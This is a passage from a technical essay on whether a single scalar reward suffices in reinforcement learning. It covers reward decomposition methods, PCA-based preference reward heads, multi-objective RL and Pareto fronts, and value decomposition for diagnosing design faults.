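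Skalse and Abate prove similar results for other goals, such as maximising one objective while keeping another above a threshold. Bowling and colleagues reply that such constraints can violate the independence axiom. Suppose a taxi firm wants the fastest service with an average safety score of at least 0. A fast trip scores 1 for speed and −1 for safety, and a careful trip scores 0 for speed and 1 for safety. The firm compares two plans, first on their own and then when a coin toss decides whether to use the plan or simply make a careful trip:

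| Plan | Alone: speed, safety | After the coin toss: speed, safety |
|---|---|---|
| Fast half the time | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.5 |
| Always fast | 1, −1 | 0.5, 0 |

The firm prefers driving fast half the time to always driving fast, which is too dangerous. If a coin toss decides between the firm's plan and a careful trip, both plans become safe enough, so the firm switches to always driving fast because it is quicker. But once the coin has selected the firm's plan, the firm faces the same choice as it did without the coin. It now drives faster because the coin could have selected the careful trip.

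This is a serious objection to using an average constraint for a single decision, but a weaker one for a fleet. Over thousands of trips, the coin flip results in careful driving about half the time, and a firm accountable for its overall accident rate has good reason to care about the average.

Absolute priorities violate continuity instead. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider a "Safety First" rule under which any chance of a catastrophe, however small, is worse than any safe result. No finite penalty can enforce this rule. If a crash loses a million points, a one in ten million risk of crashing lowers the expected score by only 0.1 points, and the taxi will accept it to gain one point. With a larger penalty, the taxi would still accept a small enough risk. Dropping continuity but keeping the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms gives an ordered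 list of numbers, in which the second counts only when the first is tied. The taxi would compare the routes' chances of staying safe and then, if those were equal, their expected rewards.

Most people do not treat their own lives this way, since they accept a tiny risk of death when they drive across town to a cheaper shop. A single number can also give the same ranking as the rule if differences in risk cannot be arbitrarily small. For example, if two routes never differ in risk by less than one in a billion, and other rewards never differ by more than 1,000 points, any penalty for a death above a trillion points is enough. The remaining problem is the practical difficulty of training with numbers of such different sizes.

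Two further limits apply even when there is only one objective. The first involves risk aversion, such as preferring a sure 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing. For tasks in which rewards build up over time, Skalse and Abate prove that, when γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce any of the standard formulas for risk aversion in every possible sequence of events. An agent's decision to take the next gamble may depend on how much it has already won, so Bowling and colleagues suggest including past winnings in the state. The second limit involves instructions about what must remain possible, such as "always be able to return to the start". A designer who knows the environment can work out which states allow a return and penalise the rest, but no single reward does this correctly in every environment.

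### Why Vamplew and colleagues want several rewards

Vamplew and colleagues argue that intelligent agents need rewards that are lists of numbers, though they agree that one number is enough for some abilities, such as imitation. Their theoretical objection is that a weighted sum can miss good compromises, as it misses model R. They also reject the claim that the scalar method is the general one, because a single number is a list of length one.

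Vamplew and colleagues' evidence from biology is less decisive. They note that pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait, and that the brain values food more as hunger rises. They conclude that even if the brain has a common currency, its exchange rates vary too much for a single objective to explain behaviour. But a scalar reward can depend on the animal's state, so a single number can also give food more value when the animal is hungry. They also accept that evolution, which they describe as optimising for reproduction alone, produced animals with many separate drives, so an agent trained on one reward might develop its own internal objectives. They reply that it is more practical to design the separate rewards directly.

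Some values may also have no common measure. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) asks how one could measure a walk on the beach and eating breakfast in the same currency. The completeness axiom assumes that this is possible. The paper, which shares an author with *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, recommends that researchers stay aware of which goals a scalar reward excludes and remain open to other ways of describing them. An agent that must act still has to pick one option, so its designer needs some rule for hard cases. That rule may be arbitrary, so the agent's choice doesn't show that anyone thought the option more valuable.

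The strongest part of the reply concerns what happens after a bad decision. Vamplew and colleagues write that an agent with a single reward can report only what situation it perceived and that its action maximised the reward. Suppose the taxi speeds past a school to save 4 minutes. It gives each minute saved one point, subtracts a safety penalty of 1 point, and logs a total of 3, against 0 for the slower road. It would choose the same road and log the same totals whether the penalty was a weight of 100 multiplied by an estimated accident risk of 0.01 or a weight of 20 multiplied by a risk of 0.05. If the true risk is 0.05, the weight may be reasonable in the first case, but the taxi has badly underestimated the danger and needs better training. In the second case, it has estimated the danger correctly, and its designer has to decide whether safety should count for more.

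A total can therefore be enough to choose an action without being enough to diagnose a mistake or revise the priorities behind the total. Vamplew and colleagues expect revisions to be common, because the engineers who set the first weights are seldom experts in law or ethics, and society's priorities change. The reward hypothesis does not help with these tasks, but it concerns only the number that an agent maximises, so a developer can fully accept it and still record the safety score, the time saved and the energy used on every trip.

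## The case for recovering the parts from many totals

A developer can record components before adding them only if someone has scored them separately, and often nobody has. A video game may show one running score for several kinds of success. A preference label records only a choice, and asking people to grade every quality of every response is expensive. Some researchers therefore try to infer the components from large numbers of totals or labels.

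Infinitely many decompositions fit the totals alone. But a log usually also records other information, such as the state of the game when points were awarded or the text of the responses that people compared. Combined with an assumption about how separate objectives behave, this information may rule out all but one decomposition, though whether that one is right depends on the assumption.

### Rewards that an agent can collect separately

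Grimm and Singh split the rewards in their grid by assuming that an agent can collect each objective separately. They judge a proposed split by training one agent for each component and adding up the rewards that the agents can expect to collect:

score = what the agents collect of their own components − what they collect of each other's

Suppose a room has two coins worth 1 point each, and an agent has time to reach only one of them. If each coin is a separate component, each agent collects 1 point of its own component and nothing of the other, so the score is 2 − 0 = 2. If each component is half of every coin, each agent collects half a point of each component whichever coin it takes, so the score is 1 − 1 = 0. If one component contains both coins, the score is at most 1, because the second agent has nothing to collect.

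A neural network splits the reward in each state into positive shares that add up to 1. Training adjusts the shares to raise the score while the agents learn to pursue their components. The procedure compares what different agents would collect from the same starting point, so it needs a simulator that can return to any earlier state.

After the grid, Grimm and Singh tried the method on three Atari games, Assault, Pacman and Seaquest, with two to eight components. The components mostly corresponded to different regions of the screen. This fits their proof that, when no reward is negative, components that score well must send their agents to at least partly different states. It also shows that if two objectives give reward in the same places, the method will split the reward by place instead of by objective.

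Training was sometimes unstable. A component could become worthless before its agent had learned to collect anything, and in one run on the grid all four corners ended up in a single component. Grimm and Singh reduced the problem by giving extra weight to the weakest component. They also learned four decompositions for each experiment and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing by score is a reasonable way to find the split that best fits the assumption, but it can't test whether the assumption is correct.

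A comparison on the grid shows how much the choice of assumption matters. An earlier method, Independently Controllable Factors, ignores rewards and looks for aspects of a situation that an agent can change one at a time. When set to find four factors, it learned to move up, down, left and right. Grimm and Singh's method learned to go to the four corners, which is also a sensible way to divide the grid into four.

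The components can be useful even if no game designer had them in mind. Grimm and Singh trained a new agent to choose among the component policies instead of joystick moves. In Seaquest and Assault, it improved faster than an ordinary agent but reached a lower final score. When they changed the games so that only rewards in one part of the screen counted, it again learned faster, and its final score was about the same as the ordinary agent's.

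### Splitting a forecast

In *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019) removed the need to return to earlier states. Their agent learns the parts while it learns to play and uses them to play better. It forecasts the probability of each possible return, which is the discounted sum of future rewards, instead of only the average return. The network produces a separate forecast for each part and combines these forecasts as if the parts were independent. For example, if two parts are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

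Independence still allows the trivial split that puts the whole return in one part, so Lin and colleagues add a second requirement. The network finds the best action for each part and forecasts the total return after each of these actions. Training increases the difference between these forecasts, which favours parts that recommend different actions.

Real objectives can fail to meet either requirement. Suppose two objectives always succeed or fail together, so the total is either 0 or 2. Independent parts can produce those totals only if one is constant and the other accounts for all the variation, so the method can't find the real objectives. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the parts of a return usually depend on each other. They built a version that allowed for this, but it played worse, which they attribute to having less data for each forecast. The second requirement causes trouble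 when two objectives call for the same action, because training then rewards the recovered parts for disagreeing when the real objectives agree.

The method was tested on six Atari games, chosen because each gives points for several kinds of success. When the reward was split into two or three parts, the agent learned faster on average over three runs than Rainbow, the strong algorithm it was built on. In Seaquest, a submarine earns points by shooting sharks and rescuing divers, and has to surface for oxygen. One part accounted for most of the reward near the surface, where the submarine delivers divers and refills its tank, and the other accounted for most of the reward from sharks. An agent that followed only the second part attacked sharks until it ran out of oxygen.

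This is an impressive split to get from a single score, although the first part still combines rescuing divers with staying alive. The researchers named the parts by watching the game. They call the step-by-step rewards they calculated from the forecasts "arbitrary" because the game gives only the full reward.

### What later work did with the idea

Another assumption is that each part of the reward depends on only a few features of the situation. *RD2* (2020), by Lin, Yang and colleagues, tested this on a small grid with a treasure worth 2 points and a moving monster that takes away 2. An agent that reaches the treasure and hits the monster at the same moment gets a total of 0, the same as when nothing happens. Grimm and Singh's method divides a total into positive shares, so it can only split that 0 into zeros, not into 2 and −2.

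The RD2 network takes the positions of the agent, the treasure and the monster as input and predicts the total as the sum of two parts. It is penalized for using many features and for using the same features in both parts. After training on totals alone, it predicted 1.92 and −1.84 when the agent met both the treasure and the monster, and 0.11 and −0.15 when the agent met neither. The total was 0 in both cases, but the network could distinguish them by the positions because it had also trained on cases where the agent met only the treasure or only the monster.

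Even here the assumption doesn't completely determine the answer. Both parts depend on the agent's position, so adding any function of that position to the treasure reward and subtracting it from the monster reward would leave the total unchanged and involve no new features. In this experiment, training happened to end close to the true values. The assumption fails more seriously when two objectives depend on the same features throughout. For example, the correctness and clarity of a written explanation both depend on nearly all of its words, so looking for a separate set of words for each would not help.

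The Atari results are less informative about recovery than they first appear. In UpNDown, jumping on a car earns 2 points and hitting a flag earns 3. The network mostly assigned these rewards to different parts, splitting a 3 into 0.13 and 2.85, for example. But the two events already have different totals, so the total alone is enough to distinguish them.

RD2 learned faster than both Rainbow and the 2019 method on the games the researchers chose. A NeurIPS reviewer of *RD2* (2020) warned that tuning on a few games can give unrepresentative results, but later wrote that the researchers' reply had dealt with the concern about the choice of games. The same reviewer called the approach "dynamics-blind" because it ignores how actions change the environment. Another asked what would happen if the network had more parts than there were sources of reward, which is a problem for anyone who doesn't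 know the true number.

Other researchers kept the technique without trying to discover hidden objectives. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) models how the returns from several sources vary together, which the 2019 method leaves out, but it starts from rewards that are already separate. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses decomposition as a computational device, so the parts need not be separate objectives. One of its examples separates positive from negative rewards so that the algorithm can take logarithms, and another separates Pac-Man's rewards by size.

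### Directions in preference data

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of recovering parts from totals to human preferences. The method starts from embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents a text. One model in the paper uses 2,048 numbers for each response. The last layer of a reward model, the reward head, multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. A set of weights is therefore a direction in the space of embeddings, and responses further along it get higher rewards.

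Their method, Decomposed Reward Models, has five steps:

1. Calculate the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses in about 550,000 comparisons, which combine labels from people and from GPT models.
2. Subtract the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's.
3. Apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences. The first direction is the one along which they vary most. Each later direction captures the most remaining variation while staying at right angles to all the earlier ones.
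4. Use each direction, and its opposite, as a reward head. Both are necessary because PCA doesn't show which end people prefer.
5. Combine the heads for a new user, giving more weight to those that better predict a few of that user's choices.

The last step uses the formula

weight of a head = e^(−its loss) ÷ sum of e^(−loss) over all heads

where the loss measures how badly the head predicts the user's choices under the Bradley-Terry model. The assumption that selects one decomposition is that distinct preferences lie along perpendicular directions of greatest variance. If no two directions have equal variance, this gives a unique answer, apart from the choice between each direction and its opposite.

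Luo and colleagues tested 100 heads, made from 50 directions and their opposites, on two benchmarks. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning. The other benchmark is Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), from which they took five categories, including humour and scientific rigour. They treated each category as a user, with 15 labelled examples per category on RewardBench and 5 on RPR. The table gives the percentage of comparisons predicted correctly. Where the researchers tried two kinds of random heads, it shows the better kind's result.

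| Model and benchmark | One trained head | Random heads | PCA heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B reward model, RPR | 71.4 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
| Llama3-8B reward model, RPR | 84.4 | 87.5 | 93.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B language model, RPR | 74.6 | 63.0 | 79.6 |
| Gemma-2B reward model, RewardBench | 73.3 | 78.7 | 81.4 |
| Llama3-8B reward model, RewardBench | 87.1 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B language model, RewardBench | 75.9 | 77.0 | 83.0 |

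The PCA heads have the best overall score every time, but in the first row, random heads account for 13.4 of the 18.6 points gained over the single trained head. Random directions have no particular meaning, so much of that gain must come from having many heads and a few labelled examples to weight them with. The trained head had no such examples. The third row is better evidence for PCA, because the random heads scored lower than the trained head there and the PCA heads scored higher.

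### How the directions got their names

PCA produces numbered directions without names. To find out what the directions represent, Luo and colleagues scored the top 100 heads on each labelled category and noted which did best. With Gemma-2B, head 9 was right on 96.4 per cent of the humour comparisons, against 69.0 per cent for the trained head. Head 12 was best for both storytelling and linguistic creativity.

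Choosing the best of 100 heads on the same examples used to report its score exaggerates its accuracy. If 100 heads guessed independently on 80 comparisons, the best would get about 64 per cent right on average. Head 9's 96.4 per cent is far above that, so it does predict humour. But it also tied for best on user-friendliness, so "the humour direction" would be a misleading name. The names also come from the benchmark's categories, which people had already separated. Luo and colleagues write that they did not examine every head by hand and that their method does not control what each one means.

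Researchers can also name a direction by comparing it with a concept's direction, which they obtain by having a language model write pairs of texts that differ in that concept. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that the result depends on which model writes the texts. They gave two models the same instructions for six concepts and compared the resulting directions on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite. The average similarity was 0.67, but for repetition it was −0.25, so the same reward could appear to favour repetition when measured with one model's texts and oppose it when measured with the other's.

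### Why variance may pick the wrong parts

The main objection to the method is that the perpendicular directions of greatest variance may not match anyone's objectives. Suppose the differences in accuracy and tidiness between paired responses are equally large and have a correlation of 0.6. The first principal component is then their sum and the second is their difference. Neither matches the objective of someone who cares only about accuracy or someone who cares only about tidiness.

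Real preferences overlap. When Luo and colleagues compared the weights that suited different categories, the weights for storytelling correlated at about 0.87 with those for both humour and creativity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, makes a similar criticism of PCA. It notes that PCA makes its directions perpendicular although features in neural networks often overlap, and that relying on variance can miss information that matters only in certain contexts. In recent tests of how well methods steer models and detect concepts, PCA did worse than most of the others.

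Luo and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect a link between variance and preference, though they call the link approximate. Their argument assumes that the differences between chosen and rejected responses average zero, which researchers can arrange by subtracting the average. But the average difference is often the best evidence of what people prefer. Suppose the chosen response is always 1 point more accurate than the rejected one, and is equally often 3 points longer or 3 points shorter. Only accuracy predicts which response is chosen. After subtracting the averages, the accuracy difference is always 0 while the length difference is still 3 or −3, so PCA ranks length first and accuracy last.

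The final equation in their argument has a related problem. It contains a constant, c, whose value they don't give. For the Bradley-Terry model c is −1/4, and with a negative c the only solution gives every feature a weight of zero. The case for the method therefore depends on its results. On RewardBench, the first direction alone did about as well as the trained head. For the Gemma-2B model, the direction scored 73.5 per cent and the head scored 73.3. That model had already been trained as a reward model, which may be why so much of the variation in its embeddings lined up with preferences.

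### Whether useful parts are enough

Defenders can reply that the directions don't have to match anyone's objectives, because combinations of them can represent those objectives. In the example of accuracy and tidiness, adding the sum and the difference gives twice the accuracy, so someone who cares only about accuracy can have a suitable reward even if no single head measures it. Luo and colleagues largely present the method this way, as an efficient and flexible way to adapt to new users. This is a good answer if the purpose is to predict choices, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know which objective a model is failing.

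*Beyond Routing Weights* (2026) points out that parts learned from preferences are not always interpretable, which makes it harder for users to understand how a system adapts to them. It describes an approach that learns many small specialist reward models from ordinary preference labels and uses only a few for each response. This approach chooses a decomposition by assuming sparsity and diversity instead of perpendicular directions.

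Eldagla and colleagues tested whether learned parts help predict what individual people want. Their method builds each person's reward from a few shared directions, using one set of weights common to everyone and a personal adjustment. They show that many sets of directions give the same rewards, so they interpret only the complete rewards.

The method worked on invented users with strongly conflicting tastes. Each user's own reward predicted 91 per cent of their choices, compared with 52 per cent for a single reward shared by everyone. The personal adjustments had no reliable benefit on two collections of real people's choices, PRISM and Community Alignment. On Community Alignment, removing them changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For new users with five labelled comparisons each, the adjustments lowered accuracy by about 1.2 points.

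This weakens the claim that success on categories such as humour, which Luo and colleagues treated as "users", will carry over to individuals. It does not directly contradict their results, because those categories have much more consistent tastes than most people do. When Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial difference in taste to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from about 54 to 83 per cent, so the method can find a strong signal there. They acknowledge that the data could still contain weaker preferences, or ones that the embeddings represent differently.

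Eldagla and colleagues also found an error in the software for LoRe, an earlier method that builds personal rewards from shared directions. The software had stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks. LoRe could therefore identify the preferred response from its punctuation, and all its directions converged on that difference. Its accuracy on data it had not been trained on was misleadingly high, at about 98 per cent, because that data had the same fault. After they corrected the formatting, accuracy fell to about 59 per cent.

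## The case for recording each objective separately

Recovering the parts of a total requires assumptions about how those parts behave, and the assumptions may be wrong. A developer whose program already scores each objective can avoid these assumptions by saving the reward profile before adding it up. Some researchers also want the agent to learn from the whole profile, and want people to decide how much each objective counts after seeing what results are possible.

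### Rewards that stay as lists

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, an agent receives a vector reward after each action, with one number for each objective. The value of a policy is then also a vector, containing the average discounted sum of each reward component under that policy.

A single score is enough to rank any two policies, but a list of scores, one for each objective, may not be. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A policy that scores (0.7, 0.5) therefore dominates one that scores (0.6, 0.5). Neither (0.7, 0.5) nor (0.5, 0.8) dominates the other, so deciding which is better requires knowing how much each objective matters. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates.

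Choosing from the front requires a utility function, which turns each list into one number. This is still scalarisation, but it happens after learning. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a public transport system that must limit both delays and pollution, and buys pollution credits whose price changes daily. Suppose one plan costs €50,000 in delays and emits 20 tonnes, and another costs €60,000 and emits 10 tonnes. The second plan is cheaper overall only when credits cost more than €1,000 a tonne. A planner who has worked out both plans in advance needs only the day's price to choose between them.

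Some objectives have no price. A new train line might shorten journeys but spoil a view, and committee members may disagree about how much the view is worth. Roijers and colleagues argue that people find it easier to choose between real alternatives than to set weights for hypothetical ones, so the committee should see the possible plans first.

Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe the usual practice of combining objectives into a single reward as "a semi-blind manual process". An engineer guesses the weights, trains an agent and adjusts the weights until the agent's behaviour is acceptable, and may stop long before finding the best compromise. They cite two studies of a clutch that had to engage quickly and smoothly. The first used a single reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several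 utility functions, some of which produced better policies than the first study's. This is only one example, and a more thorough search over single rewards might have narrowed the gap.

### A compromise that no weighted sum selects

A thorough search over weights can still fail. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. The owner prefers the third site because it partly satisfies two groups of clients. Suppose the sites yield these amounts per day, in tonnes:

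| Site | Copper, tin | Sum with weights 0.7, 0.3 | Sum with weights 0.5, 0.5 | Sum with weights 0.3, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Site C is on the Pareto front, because A yields less tin and B yields less copper. But as with model R, no weights select it, because A or B always scores at least 0.5. If C yielded (0.6, 0.6), any copper weight between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

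The table also shows why weights are hard to tune. Raising the copper weight from 0.49 to 0.51 moves all the equipment from B to A, but raising it further, to 0.99, changes nothing.

Another rule, the Tchebycheff rule, can select C. It measures how far each option falls short of an ideal, here (1, 1), on each objective and multiplies each shortfall by that objective's weight. It then picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 for A and B but 0.3 for C.

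This rule is hard to use in training because most reinforcement learning algorithms add the reward for one step to the value of what follows, and the rule, like the lower of two averages, can't be split into rewards that add up over time. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses several nonlinear rules that could in principle reach compromises like C. It notes that replacing estimated values with the returns from actual runs, one way to make these rules work, makes the training signal too noisy.

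### When the gap matters

The owner could toss a coin each morning to choose between A and B. The average yield would be (0.5, 0.5), which beats C on both minerals, so C would no longer be on the front. Alternating between A and B also beats C, as long as the discount factor is above 2/3.

Roijers and colleagues conclude that an agent needs the full Pareto front only when it can't randomize and the utility function may be nonlinear. Otherwise, the policies that are optimal for some weighted sum of the objectives are enough, because mixing them produces every other compromise worth having. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that a mixture of at most K policies is enough for K objectives in the problems it studies. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) uses weighted sums for this reason,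 relying on a result from Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, that the set of achievable values is convex once random policies are allowed.

This is a serious reply to the mining example, but it doesn't fully justify using the weighted sum. With equal weights, A, B and every mixture of them score 0.5, so the sum gives the owner no reason to choose the even mixture. The owner still has to look at the two yields separately.

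Mixing is also unsuitable when each outcome matters by itself. Suppose A, B and C are medical treatments, scored on pain relief and freedom from side effects. Tossing a coin to choose between A and B gives a good average on both scores, but each patient gets either no relief or severe side effects. Hayes and colleagues distinguish the utility of the average outcome from the average utility of the outcomes. If utility is the lower of the two scores, the coin toss has a utility of 0.5 by the first measure and 0 by the second, while C has 0.4 by both. A doctor should use the second measure, but a mine owner who fills monthly orders can use the first.

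The gap occurs in some experiments but not in others. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared methods in small test environments and found that weighted sums missed solutions in the dented parts of the front. The Tchebycheff rule found several more solutions. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of undominated options instead of one score, did best and missed only one solution in one environment. But *Harmony Harness* (2026), which tuned the software that surrounds an AI agent, found little conflict between its objectives. In a search on one benchmark, the early rounds had two undominated versions. In the last round, one version was best on both objectives, so any positive weights would select it.

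### One forecast for each component

An agent can also keep the components separate while pursuing their weighted sum, an approach MacGlashan and colleagues call value decomposition. Many algorithms learn a function Q(s, a), which forecasts the discounted sum of future rewards if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy. In value decomposition, the agent learns a separate forecast Qᵢ for each component.

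The separate forecasts add up to the usual one. Let Rᵢ be the reward from component i at time t, and let E stand for the average over everything that might happen under the policy. Then

Q(s, a) = E[sum over t of γᵗ × (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …)]

= w₁ × E[sum over t of γᵗR₁] + w₂ × E[sum over t of γᵗR₂] + …

= w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + …

The second line follows because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when the components are strongly correlated. The method therefore doesn't require the independence assumption that Lin and colleagues used to split a single score.

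Suppose a spacecraft can fire its engine or coast. The predicted rewards for firing are 60 for landing, −10 for crashing and −5 for engine use, a total of 45. For coasting they are 50, −20 and 0, a total of 30. The totals reveal only that firing is better by 15, which the separate predictions break down into a gain of 10 from a better chance of landing, a gain of 10 from a lower risk of crashing and a loss of 5 for engine use. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues use such comparisons to explain an agent's decisions with as few types of reward as possible.

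### Why the forecasts must share a policy

The derivation works only if every Qᵢ is computed for the same policy, so it fails if each Qᵢ is computed for the policy that would be best for its own component.

Suppose an agent can turn left or right. Two coins are on the left, one worth 1 point for component 1 and the other worth 1 point for component 2, but the agent has time to take only one. Turning right earns 0.6 points for each component. If both components have a weight of 1, turning left earns a total of 1 point and turning right earns 1.2.

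Suppose the forecast for each component assumes that the agent will always do what is best for that component. Both forecasts then give the left a value of 1, each assuming that the agent will take a different coin. The sum is 2, so the agent turns left, but it can collect only 1 there. If both forecasts assume the same choice of coin, one is 1 and the other is 0. They then add up to the correct value of 1, and the agent turns right.

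Russell and Zimdars found in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that running Q-learning separately for each component leads to worse decisions overall, because each learner assumes that the best action for its own component will follow. Sarsa instead learns from the action the agent takes next, so all the forecasts describe the shared policy and the agent can learn the best policy for the sum. MacGlashan and colleagues criticize the Hybrid Reward Architecture, a later method, for the same flaw as separate Q-learning. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that inconsistent forecasts are also a poor basis for explanations, and use a version of Q-learning that converges to the correct forecasts.

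### Finding faults in a design

MacGlashan and colleagues used the separate forecasts to look for problems in two simulated tasks. In Lunar Lander, the spacecraft task, the reward has nine components. Most of the forecasts matched the rewards the agent later received, but after touchdown the landing forecast stayed flat when it should have risen.

The cause was in the simulator, which waited many steps after touchdown before giving the landing reward. The agent's observations didn't change during the wait, so it couldn't predict how soon the reward would come. The researchers added an observation that measured how long the spacecraft had been still. In tests on 200 successful landings, the typical error in the landing forecast over the last 25 steps fell from 5.61 to 1.05, and the correlation between forecast and result rose from 0.52 to almost 1.

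The crash forecast had another error. It was sometimes positive, even though crashing can only lose points. Capping it at zero made it easier to interpret but did not improve the agent's performance. An error like this is much harder to notice in a combined forecast, which can correctly be positive or negative.

The second task, Bipedal Walker Hardcore, requires a two-legged robot to cross obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling influenced the agent's actions more than the reward for moving forward, and many agents learned to stand still. The researchers reduced the weight of the falling penalty to 0.01, then gradually raised it to almost 1 over a million training steps. Across ten runs, these agents moved forward significantly more during the first 200,000 steps than agents with a constant weight.

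These demonstrations used well-known tasks, and the researchers write that their agents eventually learned good policies without the fixes. The demonstrations show that designers can use separate forecasts to locate a fault. Nobody compared designers who had the forecasts with designers who did not, so how much time the method would save on a new problem is unknown from this work.

### What the separation costs

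Saving the profile takes almost no extra work if the program has already calculated it. Learning a forecast for each component is harder. MacGlashan and colleagues added value decomposition to soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for control tasks, and tested it in eight environments. Their first version performed significantly worse than the original algorithm.

Soft actor-critic learns two forecasts and uses the lower one to avoid being too optimistic. Applying this rule to each component separately can make the total far too pessimistic. Suppose one network forecasts 5 and 1 for two components, and the other forecasts 2 and 5. The lower total is 6, but the lower forecasts for each component add up to only 3. The researchers fixed this by taking all the components from the network with the lower total. They also used a method that stops one component's errors from dominating the training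 of the others. With both changes, the new algorithm did slightly better overall than the original, but on Bipedal Walker Hardcore it completed 26 training steps per second, against 174 for the original.

The forecasts also describe only the current policy. They can show how that policy would score under new weights, but not how an agent trained with those weights would behave. GRPO compares the rewards of complete responses and has no forecasts to split, so language model developers who use it have to keep the rewards separate in another way, such as normalising each one before adding them.

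A more basic problem is knowing what to record. Hayes and colleagues imagine a traffic-control agent that treats a city's pollution as one objective. A map later shows high pollution near a school. Two traffic plans could have the same total pollution and identical profiles even if one exposed the school to three times as much pollution as the other. The developers would have to divide pollution into two objectives, one for the whole city and one for sensitive places. A component is often a combined score itself, so separating pollution from delays still leaves many things added together.

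Each component also needs a valid measure. If a judge's overall impression of an answer affects the score on every criterion, five scores may contain little more information than one.

Finally, the Pareto front may leave too many options. If 100 policies have random scores that are independent across objectives, on average about 5 of them will be on the front with two objectives, 14 with three and 28 with four. Hayes and colleagues warn that the front is typically too large and may take too much computation to find. They recommend starting with what is known about the user's priorities and looking only for policies that could suit those priorities.

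### Does this only postpone the weighting?

A sceptic can object that people with separate scores still have to make a single decision. The city will run one traffic plan, and whoever chooses it has to decide how much delay is worth a given reduction in pollution. Roijers and colleagues accept this, writing that the conversion to a single utility may take place only in the user's mind, "but it nonetheless occurs".

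They argue that the later decision is better informed. The people responsible for the results can also make it instead of the engineers, and can see what each option would sacrifice. Separate scores also make a mistake easier to diagnose, as with the taxi that sped past a school. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a household robot breaks a vase. A combined score shows only that swerving would have lowered the expected total by 3.451. Separate scores show that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5 per cent.

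A late decision can still be opaque, though. An engineer who sets weights in advance leaves a record that anyone can inspect, but a committee that picks a plan from a list may never say how it compared the objectives. Observers can infer some of this from its choices. If the committee uses a weighted sum with weights that add up to 1 and prefers (0.7, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.8), the first objective must have a weight above 0.6. If a later choice implies a weight below 0.6, the committee has changed its priorities, made a mistake or used some other rule. This check is possible only if someone kept the separate scores for both the chosen and the rejected options.

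Postponing the decision also makes it easier to change. Vamplew and colleagues expect the first weights to need revision, so they propose learning a set of policies for different priorities, choosing one, and reviewing its results. If the priorities were wrong, the overseer switches to another policy in the set without retraining. If the forecasts were wrong, the agent needs more training, and if an objective was missing, the developers have to change the system itself.

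They also want an agent to recognise trade-offs that it has no guidance on. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system should ask a person or shut down safely if there is time, and otherwise act and report what it did so that people can review the decision.

Training many policies in advance is practical for a small control problem but takes a lot of compute for a large language model. A developer who has trained only one model can use saved profiles to see which objective suffered, but will usually need more training to improve it.

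## Whether human choices reveal the reasons behind them

A developer can save a reward profile only if its scores are explicit. When a person chooses between two responses, the preference label reduces a combined score to a yes or no, and the developer who collects it sees neither the component scores nor their weights.

### Two explanations of a 60 per cent win rate

Suppose 1,000 people compare answer A, which is right but untidy, with answer B, which is tidy but wrong, and 600 choose A. A developer who assumes the Bradley-Terry model would conclude that everyone is close to indifferent but gives A a slightly higher reward. The gap that produces a 60 per cent win rate is the natural logarithm of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 0.405. But the same votes would also result if 600 people judged only by accuracy and 400 only by tidiness, in which case the two groups would disagree and nobody would be close to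 indifferent.

Asking the same people about a second, similar pair would help distinguish the two explanations, whereas asking another million people about the first pair would give 60 per cent again. If everyone shares a gap of 0.405 and each choice is an independent draw, a person makes the same choice both times 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with every time if each person sticks to one objective. This check requires a record of who gave each label, and developers often pool labels without one.

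Comparing more responses can also rule out a shared reward, because log odds add across comparisons in the Bradley-Terry model. If A beats B 60 per cent of the time (log odds of 0.405) and B beats C equally often, A must beat C 69 per cent of the time (log odds of 0.81). If A beats C only half the time, no single reward fits.

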